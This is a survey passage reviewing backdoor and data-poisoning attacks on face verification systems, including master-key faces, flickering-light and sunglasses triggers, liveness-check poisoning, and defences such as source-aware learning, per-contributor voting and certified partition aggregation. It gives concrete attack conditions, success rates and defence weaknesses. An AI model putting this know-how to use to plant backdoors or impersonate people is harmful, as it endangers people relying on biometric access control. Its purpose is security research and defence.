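An attacker would not need an insider if his face matched every enrolled user. Guo, Tondi and Barni built a backdoor with this effect into a network that decides whether two pictures show the same person (*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, 2021). They trained it on pairs of pictures from VGGFace2, half showing one person twice and half showing two people. In a small share of the pairs, they replaced one picture with a photograph of the attacker and labelled the pair "same".

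The trigger is the attacker's own face in any new photograph, and it also works against users who enrol after the attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that poisoning 1% of the pairs gave an attack success rate above 90%, with 94% accuracy on clean data.

Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls training, as a company that sells trained models would. This assumption matters more than the low percentage of poisoned pairs, because a contributor supplies only pictures with names, and the developer forms the pairs. To get his face into 1% of all pairs with the label "same", a contributor would have to submit about four photographs of himself under each of the 8,077 names, or some 32,000 in total.

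Even then, the developer would also form pairs from pictures with different names. About as many of these pairs would show the attacker beside a stranger with the label "different", so the network would train on contradictory labels for his face.

Le Roux and colleagues tried something close to this on modern embedding models by adding a trigger to random people's pictures and shuffling the names. They also tried changing the training loss. None of these attacks succeeded more than 15.2% of the time, and the highest rates came from models that had trained badly. A master key seems to be a risk from whoever trains the model, and there is little evidence that a contributor could make one.

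### Whose identity an attacker can take

A contributor who submits only correctly labelled photographs of himself can at most make other people pass as him. To do this in a fixed-list system, he needs a trigger that works with correct labels, such as the Narcissus pattern, which required three pictures on PubFig.

An employee could use such a backdoor to let an outsider into the building, have a colleague clock in for him, or create an alibi by having someone else appear on camera under his name. A person on a watchlist might wear the trigger to pass as the contributor. But the impostor gets only the contributor's own access rights, and the system logs the contributor's name. If an employee wants to get into the director's office, it doesn't help him to have the system mistake the director for him.

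To impersonate someone, the attacker needs poisoned photos filed under that person's name. If he can choose the label, he can open an account in the victim's name and upload photos of other people wearing the trigger. The collector may notice that the faces do not match, especially if the real person has an account too. A careless or bribed annotator could also file the photos under the victim's name, without a fake account.

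If training photographs are scraped from the web, the attacker can also publish slightly altered photographs of a public figure with truthful captions, so the labels are correct even though the target is someone else. This is harder with a private person who has few pictures online. Either way, he could then enter a building or open an account as the victim, or leave a false record of where the victim was.

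The victim can submit the poisoned pictures himself. *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who controls the lamps in the room where people register their faces. Phone cameras record a picture line by line, so a lamp that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves coloured stripes across the picture. The victim's correctly labelled photographs then contain these stripes. Later the attacker stands under a similar lamp and claims to be the victim.

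The attack's best success rates were 88% in simulation and 40% with real lamps and phones, with up to three attempts. These figures cover two mechanisms. If the operator retrains a classifier on the registration photographs, the stripes can become a learned backdoor. If the operator uses a fixed embedding model, the model learns nothing from the photographs, and the attack relies on the stripes making the stored picture and the new one look alike.

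### Glasses, beards and a sticky note

A physical object looks slightly different in every photograph. *Trembling triggers* points out that earlier attacks on face recognition used identical triggers in training and testing, although the practical danger depends on how the model responds to approximate ones. Wenger and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. They used 3,205 photographs of people, with nine facial accessories as possible triggers. Like Chen and colleagues, who used glasses as a trigger, they relied on false labels.

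In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, Dao, Doan and Wong asked whether a real object could work as a trigger if every label was correct and no training picture showed the object. In their example, the system identifies an employee as the chief executive when he wears a particular pair of sunglasses. The attacker photographs the employee in the sunglasses, then makes faint changes to ordinary pictures of the executive. Much as in the Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks, the changes make these pictures imitate either the features of the employee's photographs or the effect those photographs would have on the model's weights if they were labelled as the executive.

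The researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without seven objects, taking 3,344 clean pictures and 9,790 with an object. They added pictures of 90 people from PubFig to make a classifier for 100 people. They started with a network pretrained on VGGFace2 and retrained either its last layer or all its layers. They poisoned 30 pictures for the sunglasses and 26 for a fake beard, about 10% of the target's pictures and under 0.3% of the training set. The table gives average attack success rates over three trials.

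| Poisoned pictures | Sunglasses, last layer retrained | Sunglasses, all layers retrained | Beard, last layer retrained | Beard, all layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target wearing the object, correct label | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Employee with the object pasted in digitally, false label | 72.7% | 17.3% | 85.7% | 59.5% |
| Employee really wearing the object, false label | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
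| Target with faint changes to match features, correct label | 98.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The first row matters most for ordinary uploads. If a user wears unusual sunglasses in some of his own photographs, that does not let anyone else pass as him, at least not with 30 pictures. The network already recognises him by his face, so training on these pictures does little to make it rely on the glasses.

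The last row shows that correct labels alone do not prevent the attack, but this attacker has access to the training data and knows the victim's type of network. Dao and colleagues also tested on all the photographs with the object, including the half used to make the poison, and chose only one pair of employee and target for each object.

In the experiments with animals, where the trigger was a tennis ball beside a cat, the attack's success depended heavily on the type of network. Poison made with one common network succeeded 81.5% of the time against the same type and at most 0.4% of the time against three others. Poison made with all four types together worked on each of them, at rates from 37.2% to 93.7%. That helps an attacker who can guess a short list of likely networks, but every victim's network in these tests was one of the four types used to make the poison.

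Le Roux and colleagues ran the best physical test on embedding models, using a beige sticky note held beside the face. They pasted 20 photographs of the note onto training pictures and trained a backdoored embedding model. Then they photographed ten people with a real note over two days. About 70% of the attempts got through the whole system when both pictures came from the same day, compared with about 20% when they came from different days. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting.

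An insider normally enrols on one day and the impostor arrives on another, so 20% is the more relevant figure. That may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly at an unattended door. The attack also failed when the hand covered two sides of the note, or when someone squeezed the note or drew a large circle on it.

### Getting past the liveness check

A backdoor in the embedding model is of little use if the liveness check rejects the picture first. An attacker can also poison the training data for that check so that it accepts a printed photograph or a video of the victim. The attacker then does not need a backdoor in the embedding model, because the picture shows the victim.

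Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried this with correct labels in *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*. They picked one picture of a face on a screen as the trigger and hid its facial features in pictures of live faces. The altered pictures still looked like live faces and kept the label "live". The attack was meant to make the check accept the face on the screen after training.

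In two settings the success rate reached 100%, but the researchers had replaced 50% and 60% of the live training pictures. In a third setting they replaced 80% and reached 43.3%. Iwamatsu and colleagues call the attack a realistic threat, but that claim seems hard to defend when data come from many contributors. One of their datasets has 165 participants, and replacing half the live pictures is like corrupting everything supplied by half the participants. The researchers also describe the check's ordinary accuracy as almost unchanged in the 50% setting, although its average error rose from 12.68% to 19.06%.

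False labels make the attack much easier. Le Roux and colleagues put triggers on pictures of fake faces and labelled them "live". With a poison rate of 10%, the check accepted at least 99.9% of fake faces with the trigger. A 10% share is still large for one contributor, and the person who labels the pictures is better placed to carry out this attack than the person who poses for them.

### Surviving the whole system

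To measure how well an attack survives a complete system, Le Roux and colleagues multiply three rates:

survival rate = detector's score × share that passes the liveness check × share of pairs that match.

For the small patch with false labels, this is 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8%. The patch fooled the embedding model almost every time, but the liveness check stopped about four out of five pictures. The wave pattern reached 71.3%, mainly because more of its pictures passed the liveness check.

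Backdoors in other parts of the system sometimes did better. When the researchers poisoned the detector's training data so that it misplaced the eyes and mouth on faces with a trigger, the later networks received badly distorted faces. They accepted many of these as live and matched them with each other, giving a survival rate of up to 93.4%. With the backdoor in the liveness check, the survival rate reached 82.5% for the wave pattern and 52.5% for glasses. Someone who uploads a selfie could hardly carry out the detector attack, because it requires falsifying the eye and mouth positions, which an annotator or a program usually supplies.

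Le Roux and colleagues conclude that a single backdoored network is enough to compromise a system. Their results support that in principle, but the exact survival rates are doubtful. In the system with these rates, they list the untampered liveness check as rejecting 96% of genuine live faces, which is too many for a system to stay in use, although the check had an error rate of 2.8% when they tested it separately.

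In a later test with an added network that filters out poor-quality pictures, the small patch's survival rate rose to 51.3%. An extra filter cannot let more pictures through, so something else about the test must have changed. The comparison between triggers is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

### Whether an outsider can reach the training data

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, reject the premise of most of these attacks, calling attacks through training data "far from feasible since [face recognition systems] are often unknown to attackers". Li, Wang and colleagues argued similarly in 2020 that database security makes it hard even for an insider to add anything to the training data.

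Chen, Shen and colleagues propose an attack that does not alter the training data. An insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern designed to dominate the features that a model extracts, and anyone with the same pattern can then pass as him. They tested it on six models, five commercial services and three devices, with success rates of up to 100%. It is not a backdoor by the definition used here, because no model learns it in training.

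The printed pattern gives attackers a serious reason not to poison an embedding model. Both attacks need an insider who enrols with the trigger, but the printed pattern needs nothing else. When Le Roux and colleagues tested it, 23.6% of attempts made it through the system described above, slightly more than with the poisoned small patch. The main advantage of poisoning is a smaller, less conspicuous trigger, which could matter if a clerk watches people enrol.

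The claim that attackers do not know the system is weaker for some collection routes than for others. If a service trains on its users' uploads, any user knows that it exists, can add pictures to its training data and can test his trigger after each update. The experiments with surrogate models suggest that he does not need to know the network type. His main difficulty is that the service will accept only a few pictures from him. This limit protects a large embedding model better than a classifier for a fixed list of a hundred employees, where 30 pictures can be enough to plant a backdoor.

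As the objection says, an attacker who poisons scraped data cannot choose which system he poisons. He can only poison a public collection and wait for somebody to use it. That does not help him get into a particular office, but it might suit a criminal who will attack any system that turns out to be vulnerable. For $1,000, Carlini and colleagues could have bought control of a share of the images in VGG Face and FaceScrub well above the 0.05% that was enough for the small patch. However, those images are labelled with the names of many different people, whereas the false-label attack put all its poisoned images under one name.

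With licensed data and pooled collections, the poisoning can happen at the supplier. A dishonest employee there knows who the customers are, which an outsider may not. The supplier may also have collected the pictures through uploads or scraping, and a licence to use them is not evidence that nobody altered them.

Outsiders often cannot tell which of these routes a commercial system depends on. Chen, Shen and colleagues treat such a system's training data as out of reach. In academic experiments, Le Roux and colleagues trained on MS1MV2, and Guo and Dao each used VGGFace2. Both datasets are public research collections, so we can infer little from them about the data a door-lock vendor or phone maker uses.

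If the embedding model were trained only on synthetic faces, a contributor could influence it only if the generator that produced those faces had learned from his photographs and reproduced the trigger. When a company buys a finished model and never retrains it, its users' uploads cannot plant a backdoor, because they serve only as reference pictures. The company still has to rely on whoever collected the training data before the sale.

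## How records of who contributed what can limit an attack

A collector who keeps source records knows which pictures came from the same contributor, even without knowing which contributors are honest. Ordinary training loses this information by merging all the pictures into one set. A learner that keeps each contributor's data separate can resist some attacks that no learner can resist on merged data. But these results apply much better to a few organisations with large, similar collections than to a crowd of people who each upload a few selfies.

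### Corrupt samples and corrupt sources

*On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) starts from an old negative result about a single dataset. If an attacker can alter a fixed share α of the samples in any way, no learning procedure can be sure of approaching the lowest possible error, however large the dataset. In one version of the result, for tasks with two classes, no procedure can guarantee an error below 2α. If the attacker controls 10% of the samples, that means an error of 20%, even when a perfect classifier exists. The attacker can make the data look the same whichever of two classifiers is correct, so more data of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

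Konstantinov and colleagues suppose that the data come from N sources, each supplying m samples, and that the learner knows which source supplied each sample. The attacker controls fewer than half of the sources. He can rewrite their data completely, and he knows all the other data and the learning procedure. The researchers prove that a learner can still approach the lowest possible error as m grows.

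Their learner first measures how much two sources differ. For every model h that it could choose, it compares the model's error on source i, written Rᵢ(h), with its error on source j. The discrepancy is the largest gap:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max |Rᵢ(h) − Rⱼ(h)|, with the maximum taken over all h.

The learner keeps a source if that source's discrepancy from at least half of the other sources is below a threshold. It then merges the data from the kept sources and trains on it as usual.

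Honest sources pass this test because they are samples from the same population. Any model makes roughly the same share of errors on each of them, and the differences shrink as the samples get larger. A corrupt source passes only if it is close to at least half of the other sources. Since fewer than half of all sources are corrupt, at least one of those it is close to must be honest. Any model's error on the corrupt source is therefore close to its error on an honest one, so the learner can include the corrupt source with little harm to the average error and does not need to identify the attacker.

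The guarantee is that, with high probability, the error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

2·s(km) + 6α·max s(m).

Here k is the number of honest sources, and s(m) is a limit on how much any model's error on m samples is likely to differ from its true error. This limit falls as m rises. The left-hand term is the error a learner would incur with only the km honest samples. The right-hand term is the additional error due to corruption. It depends on m, the size of a single source, because the learner has to assess each source separately. The maximum accounts for any differences between sources in how quickly s falls.

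Under this guarantee, if α is small, an honest participant does better by sharing data than by learning from his own data alone, even though some other participants are malicious.

The guarantee no longer holds if the learner first merges the groups. Konstantinov and colleagues show that, for some tasks, an attacker who controls a share α of the sources can then push the error above α/(8(1 − α)) with a probability of more than 5%. For α = 10%, this is an error of about 1.4%, and it does not shrink as the data grow, whatever robust procedure the learner applies to the merged set. The attacker still controls only whole sources, so the learner's advantage lay in knowing which samples came from the same source.

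They also prove a lower bound for learners that do use the groups. For some tasks, the error exceeds α/(8m) with a probability of more than 5%, where α is the share of corrupt sources and m is the number of samples per source. This bound does not depend on N, the number of sources. If α is fixed, the learner can therefore approach the lowest possible error only if each source supplies more samples. If the number of corrupt sources stays fixed while honest ones join, α shrinks and the bound falls.

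### What the guarantee is worth with 20 samples each

The formula becomes concrete for a learner that chooses among 1,000 possible models. A standard calculation then gives

s(m) = √(ln(2 × 1,000/δ′) / 2m),

where δ′ is the permitted chance of failure. For 95% confidence overall, the theorem sets δ′ to 0.05/2 in the left-hand term and to 0.05/(2N) in the right-hand term. The table shows the results when 10% of the sources are corrupt.

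| Sources | Samples per source | 2·s(km) | 6α·max s(m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.035 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.48 |

With 20 samples per source, the learner's error could be more than 40 percentage points above the best possible, so the guarantee is nearly useless. With 2,000 samples per source, the excess is at most about 4 points. Having a thousand times as many sources does not help, and it slightly increases the error due to corruption because the learner has more chances to misjudge a source.

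The figure of 0.40 is an upper limit on the damage. The lower bound for the same case is 0.0006, so the theory does not determine how badly a learner with 20 samples per source would do. However, 1,000 possible models is very few compared with what a neural network can represent, and a richer choice of models makes s larger. The analysis also ignores computing time. With 1,000 sources there are 499,500 pairs, and each needs a search through all the models for the largest gap.

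### Why this does not settle the matter for faces

The theorem assumes that every honest source is a random sample from the same population, which isn't true of uploaded selfies. Suppose Alice uploads 20 pictures labelled "Alice" and Bob uploads 20 labelled "Bob". A model that always answers "Alice" is right on all of her pictures and wrong on all of his, so the discrepancy between these two honest users is 1, the highest possible value. The same is true of any other pair of users, so no user would be close to half of the others, and the learner would classify no one as trusted. Most users also supply too few pictures, closer to 20 than 2,000.

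The assumption is more plausible when organisations collect the same kind of material. For instance, several laboratories might each use similar cameras and volunteers to produce pictures of live and fake faces for a liveness check.

A more basic difficulty is that the theorem limits the average error on ordinary inputs. Pictures with the trigger are so rare among those inputs that a model can satisfy the bound and still contain a working backdoor.

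The comparison of sources could easily miss the poison too. Suppose an attacker supplies 2,000 samples, of which 40 are poisoned and the rest are what an honest contributor would have sent. The poison changes any model's error on that source by at most 40/2,000, or 0.02. The calculation in the example above allows two honest sources of this size to differ by about 0.13 through chance alone. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for such differences, so 0.02 would not stand out. Even fewer poisoned samples can be enough for an attack, since the clean-label attack Narcissus needed only 25 pictures on CIFAR-10.

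A collector who has a small set of data that he trusts can do without the honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with such a reference set S_T. They give source i a weight wᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and choose the weights that minimise

Σ wᵢ d(Sᵢ, S_T) + λ √(Σ wᵢ²/mᵢ).

The left-hand sum favours sources that resemble the reference set. The square root discourages the learner from relying on a few small sources, and λ sets the balance between the two effects.

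In one experiment, researchers divided pictures of animals into 60 groups of about 500, kept one group as the reference set and corrupted up to all 59 of the others. They tested six kinds of corruption, such as shuffled labels and blurred pictures, on 85 recognition tasks. With 50 corrupt groups, their method clearly beat training on the merged data in 468 of the 510 combinations of task and corruption, and never did clearly worse. Methods that take a median across sources worked reasonably well until about half of the sources were corrupt, then failed.

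That is good evidence that a trusted set helps against gross corruption. But none of the six kinds of corruption was a backdoor, and the reference set contains no triggers, so a source with a few poisoned pictures would still look much like a clean one.

### One model for each contributor

Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, apply the grouping directly to backdoors. They observe that in earlier work, the defender has no say in how the data are collected. If an attacker poisoned the data by contributing to it, there must be other contributors. A collector can tag each picture with the account it came from, and the tag can be anonymous.

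Their defence has four steps:

1. For each contributor, take that contributor's pictures with their labels.
2. Add everyone else's pictures, but without their labels.
3. Train a separate model on this mixture, using a semi-supervised method, which learns from labelled and unlabelled pictures together.
4. Show each new picture to all the models and combine their answers by a vote.

Suppose one contributor puts a patch on pictures of horses and labels them "aeroplane". Only the model trained on that contributor's labels learns from the patch and the false label together. The other models train on the patched horses without labels, so nothing in their training data links the patch to aeroplanes. When someone later shows the system a patched horse, the model trained on the attacker's labels predicts "aeroplane" and the others outvote it.

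Dawson and colleagues tested this with five contributors. An attacker supplied 10% of the training set, put a conspicuous patch on each of his pictures and labeled them all as his target class. The honest contributors supplied the rest in equal amounts. The table shows the share of test pictures that each system classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, no trigger | Ordinary training, trigger | One model per contributor, no trigger | One model per contributor, trigger |
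|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.03% | 9.81% | 97.58% | 97.14% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 87.28% | 12.29% | 93.40% | 93.41% |
| German traffic signs | 93.50% | 0.48% | 98.06% | 97.59% |

The ordinary model's 12.29% accuracy on CIFAR-10 means the attack worked almost every time, because a tenth of the test pictures belong to the target class and count as correct when the model assigns them to it. With one model per contributor, the trigger made no measurable difference.

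Accuracy on clean colour pictures is higher with the defence in the table, but this does not show that the defence caused the increase. The two systems used different networks and training methods, and the researchers did not try to get the best possible result from either.

### Who wins the vote

The defence also worked against three simultaneous attackers, who together had poisoned 30% of the data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 92.5% for each of their triggers, even though three of the five models came from attackers. Each attacker used a different trigger and target class. According to Dawson and colleagues, a model with a backdoor for one trigger does not generally respond to another, so the other two attackers' models classify the picture correctly and, together with the two clean models, outvote the backdoored model four to one.

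The actual margin may have been narrower. Each attacker gave all of his pictures the same label, so a model trained only on those pictures may have predicted that label for everything, with or without a trigger. The vote would then have been two for the correct label and one for each of three different targets, so the correct label would still have won. A cleverer attacker would mix poisoned pictures with correctly labeled ones, so that the model trained on them behaved normally most of the time.

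If the three attackers had agreed on one trigger and one target class, their models could have won the vote three to two. Dawson and colleagues did not test this case. It is the obvious one to worry about, because attackers who work together would choose a common target, and three accounts may belong to the same person.

Voting by contributor can even help such an attacker. In the experiment, the three had 30% of the data but 60% of the votes. Under ordinary training, opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker unless he also uploads more pictures. But when each account has a vote, a nearly empty account counts as much as a large one, and fake accounts can be easy to create. A collector could give votes only to contributors with a minimum amount of data or a verified identity.

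Dawson and colleagues say that their defence works against any kind of backdoor trigger, but they tested it only against attacks that use false labels. The defence is meant to work by removing the false label, which breaks the link between trigger and target class. In a clean-label attack, the label is true, so removing it may achieve little. The semi-supervised method used for the colour pictures lets a model predict the labels of unlabelled pictures and then train on its confident predictions. An honest contributor's model would probably label a picture of a bird with a faint trigger as "bird" and train on it with that label. The trigger could then reach every model through the unlabelled pictures. Testing the defence against Narcissus would show how serious this problem is.

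The researchers ran no experiments on faces, citing ethical concerns about the technology. The design would not suit a service where people upload selfies, because a model trained only on Alice's pictures has one label to predict, and a vote among such models cannot tell Alice from Bob. The experiments did not have this problem because random splits gave every contributor pictures of all classes. The closest match in face recognition is a classifier for a company's staff, trained on pictures of the same employees from several offices or agencies.

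### Votes that come with a guarantee

Dawson and colleagues' defence succeeded in experiments, but a new attack could defeat it. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) use a similar vote but prove how much poison it can withstand. Their method does not need source records. A fixed formula turns each picture into a number that determines which of k parts of the dataset the picture joins. They train one classifier on each part alone and take the most common answer.

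Adding or removing a picture affects only one part, so it can change only one classifier and one vote. The formula assigns each picture to a part using only that picture, so an attacker cannot move other people's pictures to a different part by adding his own.

Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers label a sign "stop", 20 label it "speed limit" and 10 give other answers. Switching one vote from "stop" to "speed limit" cuts the lead of 50 by two. After 24 switches "stop" still wins, 46 to 44, but a 25th makes it a tie. So adding or removing up to 24 pictures, whatever they contain, cannot change the answer. In general, the safe number of added or removed pictures is about half the lead.

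Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added or removed pictures on MNIST, 20 on the German traffic signs and nine on CIFAR-10. Altering a picture counts as two changes, one removal and one addition. The 25 pictures of Narcissus are well beyond the guaranteed nine, so the proof does not rule out that attack, though the attack might still fail against the vote.

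The guarantee covers backdoors because it holds for any test picture, including one with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that the trigger must not fool classifiers trained on clean data, because the vote only preserves the answer that clean training would have given. Protecting the training data cannot help against something like Le Roux and colleagues' patterned mask, which also worked on an unpoisoned model.

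### The price in accuracy

Guaranteeing an answer against many changes to the training data requires many classifiers, which leaves each with very little to learn from. To withstand 500 changes, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 1,000 votes, so there must be at least 1,000 classifiers. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so each classifier would get at most 60 on average, which can be enough for handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, withstanding the 25 poisoned pictures of the Narcissus attack would take at least 50 classifiers, even if they all agreed, with at most 1,000 pictures each on average.

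Splitting the training data among many classifiers works worse for face recognition. If a collection has 50 pictures of each person, each of 50 classifiers would get only one picture per person. The protection is weakest when each class has few pictures, which is also when a few poisoned pictures make up a large share of the class.

Levine and Feizi reduce the loss of accuracy with a semi-supervised version, in which every classifier trains on all the pictures but uses only the labels from its own part. For half of the test pictures, this version withstands more than 600 false labels on MNIST, more than 300 on CIFAR-10 and 176 on the traffic signs. Accuracy on MNIST stayed above 93%, but ordinary networks get about 99% of these digits right, so even on this easy task the protection may lead to several times as many errors.

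The proof for this version assumes that the attacker changes only the labels, not the pictures. Dawson and colleagues also share the pictures among all the models, but the attackers they consider alter the pictures, so they could not use this guarantee.

Later methods are designed to get more protection from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) divides the data into smaller parts and trains each classifier on a combination of them, using each part in several classifiers according to a planned pattern. A poisoned picture then affects several votes, but the guarantee improves overall. Bagging, an older technique, trains each classifier on a random selection of the data and gives a guarantee that holds with a certain probability.

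*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n samples to learn, no method can withstand more than roughly N/n poisoned samples in a dataset of N. The conjecture has not been proved in general. If it is true, voting among classifiers trained on different parts of the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the classifiers use the most data-efficient learning method. For a person with 50 pictures and a system that needs ten to recognise someone, N/n is only five, so a constant factor can still matter a good deal.

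### Letting the parts follow the contributors

With source records, the collector could change this scheme to assign each picture to a part by its contributor instead of its content, so that everything from one account goes to the same classifier. The proof works as before, with contributors in place of pictures. If the lead is 50 votes, the answer is safe against any 24 malicious contributors, however many pictures each supplied.

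Dividing the training data by contributor suits collections where one source can supply a lot of data. With the original scheme, an attacker who adds 500 pictures can spread them over hundreds of classifiers. When the data are divided by contributor, he needs another account for each additional vote. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the collector can stop one person from opening many accounts. It also depends on accurate records, because an attacker who can file his pictures under other people's accounts can influence their votes too. In scraped data, the natural unit is probably the domain owner, since one person can run many web addresses.

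Splitting the training data by contributor does not work when the classifiers must identify people from their selfies. All of Alice's pictures go to one classifier, so the others cannot learn to recognize her. With 100 classifiers, the only one that can output "Alice" may be outvoted by as much as 99 to one.

Voting could still make sense for face embedding models, which can compare people who were not in their training data. The collector could train several embedding models on different groups of contributors and use each one to judge whether two pictures show the same person. Le Roux and colleagues filed their poisoned pictures under a single false name. If those pictures came from one account, they would reach only one of the models. Splitting the data would again reduce accuracy. If 20 models divided the roughly 8,000 people in VGGFace2, each would train on about 400 of them, and a person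 at the door would have to wait for 20 comparisons. None of the work on voting described here tests this arrangement.

A service that cannot train so many models can still use its records to enforce upload limits and to screen or remove everything from a suspicious account.

### What no training procedure can rule out

Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove that some risk remains however the learner treats its sources. Take any bad result of training, such as a model that mistakes one particular stranger for the director. Even if everybody is honest, this may happen now and then, depending on which pictures people happen to supply. Call its probability μ. An attacker who controls k of m contributors, and can corrupt a share p of what each of them sends, can raise the probability to about

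μ^(1 − pk/m).

Whenever it is the attacker's turn to supply a sample, he draws one that an honest contributor might have sent, simulates how the rest of the data collection could go, and checks whether the final model would have the flaw he wants. If it would, he submits the sample. Otherwise, he draws another and repeats the process. Each sample looks normal by itself and has a correct label, so inspecting samples individually does not reveal the attack. However, the attacker must be able to draw realistic samples of everyone's data and repeat the training many times, which would be difficult for someone who just uploads photographs.

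An attacker who fully controls half of the contributors can raise a probability of 1% to at least 10%, whatever the learning procedure, even if it has built-in defences. With a tenth of the contributors, the guaranteed increase is from 1% to about 1.6%, and with one in a thousand it is negligible. An attack designed for a particular procedure can raise the probability much more.

The theorem is of little use for judging how dangerous backdoors are, because the attack it describes amplifies flaws that could have arisen anyway. A model would hardly ever learn by accident to respond reliably to one odd pair of glasses. If the probability of that were one in a million, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the contributors would raise it only to about four in a million by this method. For the same reason, the theorem is compatible with the guarantee of Konstantinov and colleagues. As each source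 grows, the probability of a high average error falls towards zero, and raising a probability that close to zero to a power slightly below 1 leaves it small.

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, finds a different limit, which depends on the size of the model. Training normally follows the average of the samples' gradients, their pushes on the weights. A common defence replaces this average by something that extreme values cannot dominate, such as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Hoang studies linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model, with H honest samples, P poisoned ones and D adjustable weights. He proves that the defence can fail completely when

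D ≥ 169 H²/P².

If a model has more than a certain number of weights, then for almost any set of honest data, an attacker can choose poison that makes training settle on any model he likes, including one with a backdoor. With one poisoned sample for every 100 honest ones, the limit is about 1.7 million weights, and modern image networks often have more.

In a space with a large number of dimensions, D, honest samples push in almost unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while an attacker can make all the poisoned samples push in the same direction. Each poisoned sample then has about √D times as much effect as an honest one, so P poisoned samples can overcome H honest ones once P√D is larger than H.

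The proof does not apply directly to face recognition. It covers neither neural networks nor other defences, and it assumes that honest data spread evenly in all directions. By the paper's constants, it also requires tens of billions of honest samples for the example with 1.7 million weights. The real requirement is probably far lower, because in Hoang's experiments with linear regression and a different defence, two poisoned samples among 5,002 did serious harm. But the attackers in those experiments manipulated the pushes directly, which a person who uploads pictures cannot do.

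Hoang expects that separating the data by source would raise the limit on how large a model can be before it becomes vulnerable. The learner would compute one push per contributor and combine them, so each contributor would count once, however much he uploads. An honest contributor's push would also be more informative because it draws on several samples. Hoang conjectures that with n samples from each honest source, the limit grows by a factor of about n, with H and P now counting sources instead of samples. If everyone supplies 50 pictures, the model could be roughly 50 times larger.

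He could not prove this, and he warns that the benefit shrinks when honest sources disagree with one another. In a face collection, honest sources differ from the start because each person's pictures train the model to predict a different name.

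## Auditing a dataset drawn from many contributors

A collector who trains one model on all contributors' pictures can still audit them by searching for signs of poison, comparing contributors, testing how readily the training process learns a backdoor, and tracing an attack that has already happened. Searching the pictures comes first because it doesn't require records of who contributed each picture, but it works best when the attacker has used many samples, false labels and a conspicuous trigger.

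### Looking for poison in the pictures

A human reviewer can spot a man's photograph labeled with a woman's name, or the same sticker on twenty people's foreheads. Faint patterns and clean-label samples are harder to catch. In a large collection, the reviewer also sees only a fraction of the pictures. If 50 of a million pictures are poisoned and the reviewer looks at 10,000 at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned picture is about 39%.

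In two well-known automatic methods, both from 2018, the collector trains a network on the suspect data and records each picture's activations in the last hidden layer, which are the numbers the network uses to compute its answer. He then compares the activations of pictures that share a label.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups with similar activations. A network trained on *BadNets* poison labels both real speed limit signs and marked stop signs "speed limit", but for different reasons, so the two should fall into different groups. The algorithm also splits clean classes, for instance into birds on water and birds in the air, so the collector has to decide which splits are suspicious, usually because one group is small and compact. If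 only 25 of 5,000 bird pictures are poisoned, the split between water and air may well be stronger than the split between clean and poisoned pictures.

Spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Mądry, gives each picture a score instead:

score(x) = ((a(x) − ā) · v)².

Here a(x) is the activation vector of picture x, ā is the average activation vector over its class, and v is the direction in which those activations vary most. The collector discards the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model. This works if the poison is the reason the activations vary so much along v.

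A short calculation shows why small numbers are a problem. Suppose that poisoned pictures make up a share ε of a class, and that their average activations lie a distance Δ from the clean average. They then add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. If the clean pictures have variance σ² in their own most variable direction, the poison matches it only when

Δ = σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

When 10% of the class is poisoned, Δ has to be about 3.3σ. In the Narcissus attack, which poisons 25 of 5,000 bird images, Δ has to be about 14σ. Correct labels make the poison harder to detect, because a poisoned picture of a bird already has most of a bird's activations, which keeps Δ small.

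Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, measured how well spectral signatures detect poisoned samples. They report precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, and recall, the share of poisoned samples that are flagged. When the trigger was a yellow square and the poisoned CIFAR-10 images had false labels, precision was 95.3% and recall was 92.4%. When the trigger was a real pair of glasses in a set of 762 face photographs, precision fell to 43.2% and recall to 67.4%, so more than half of the flagged photographs were not poisoned, even though the attacker had poisoned a tenth of the training set. For a clean-label backdoor in a malware detector, precision was 2.1% and recall was 15.1%.

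### Five defences against Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues tried five other defences on CIFAR-10 models with the Narcissus backdoor, and none reliably stopped the attack.

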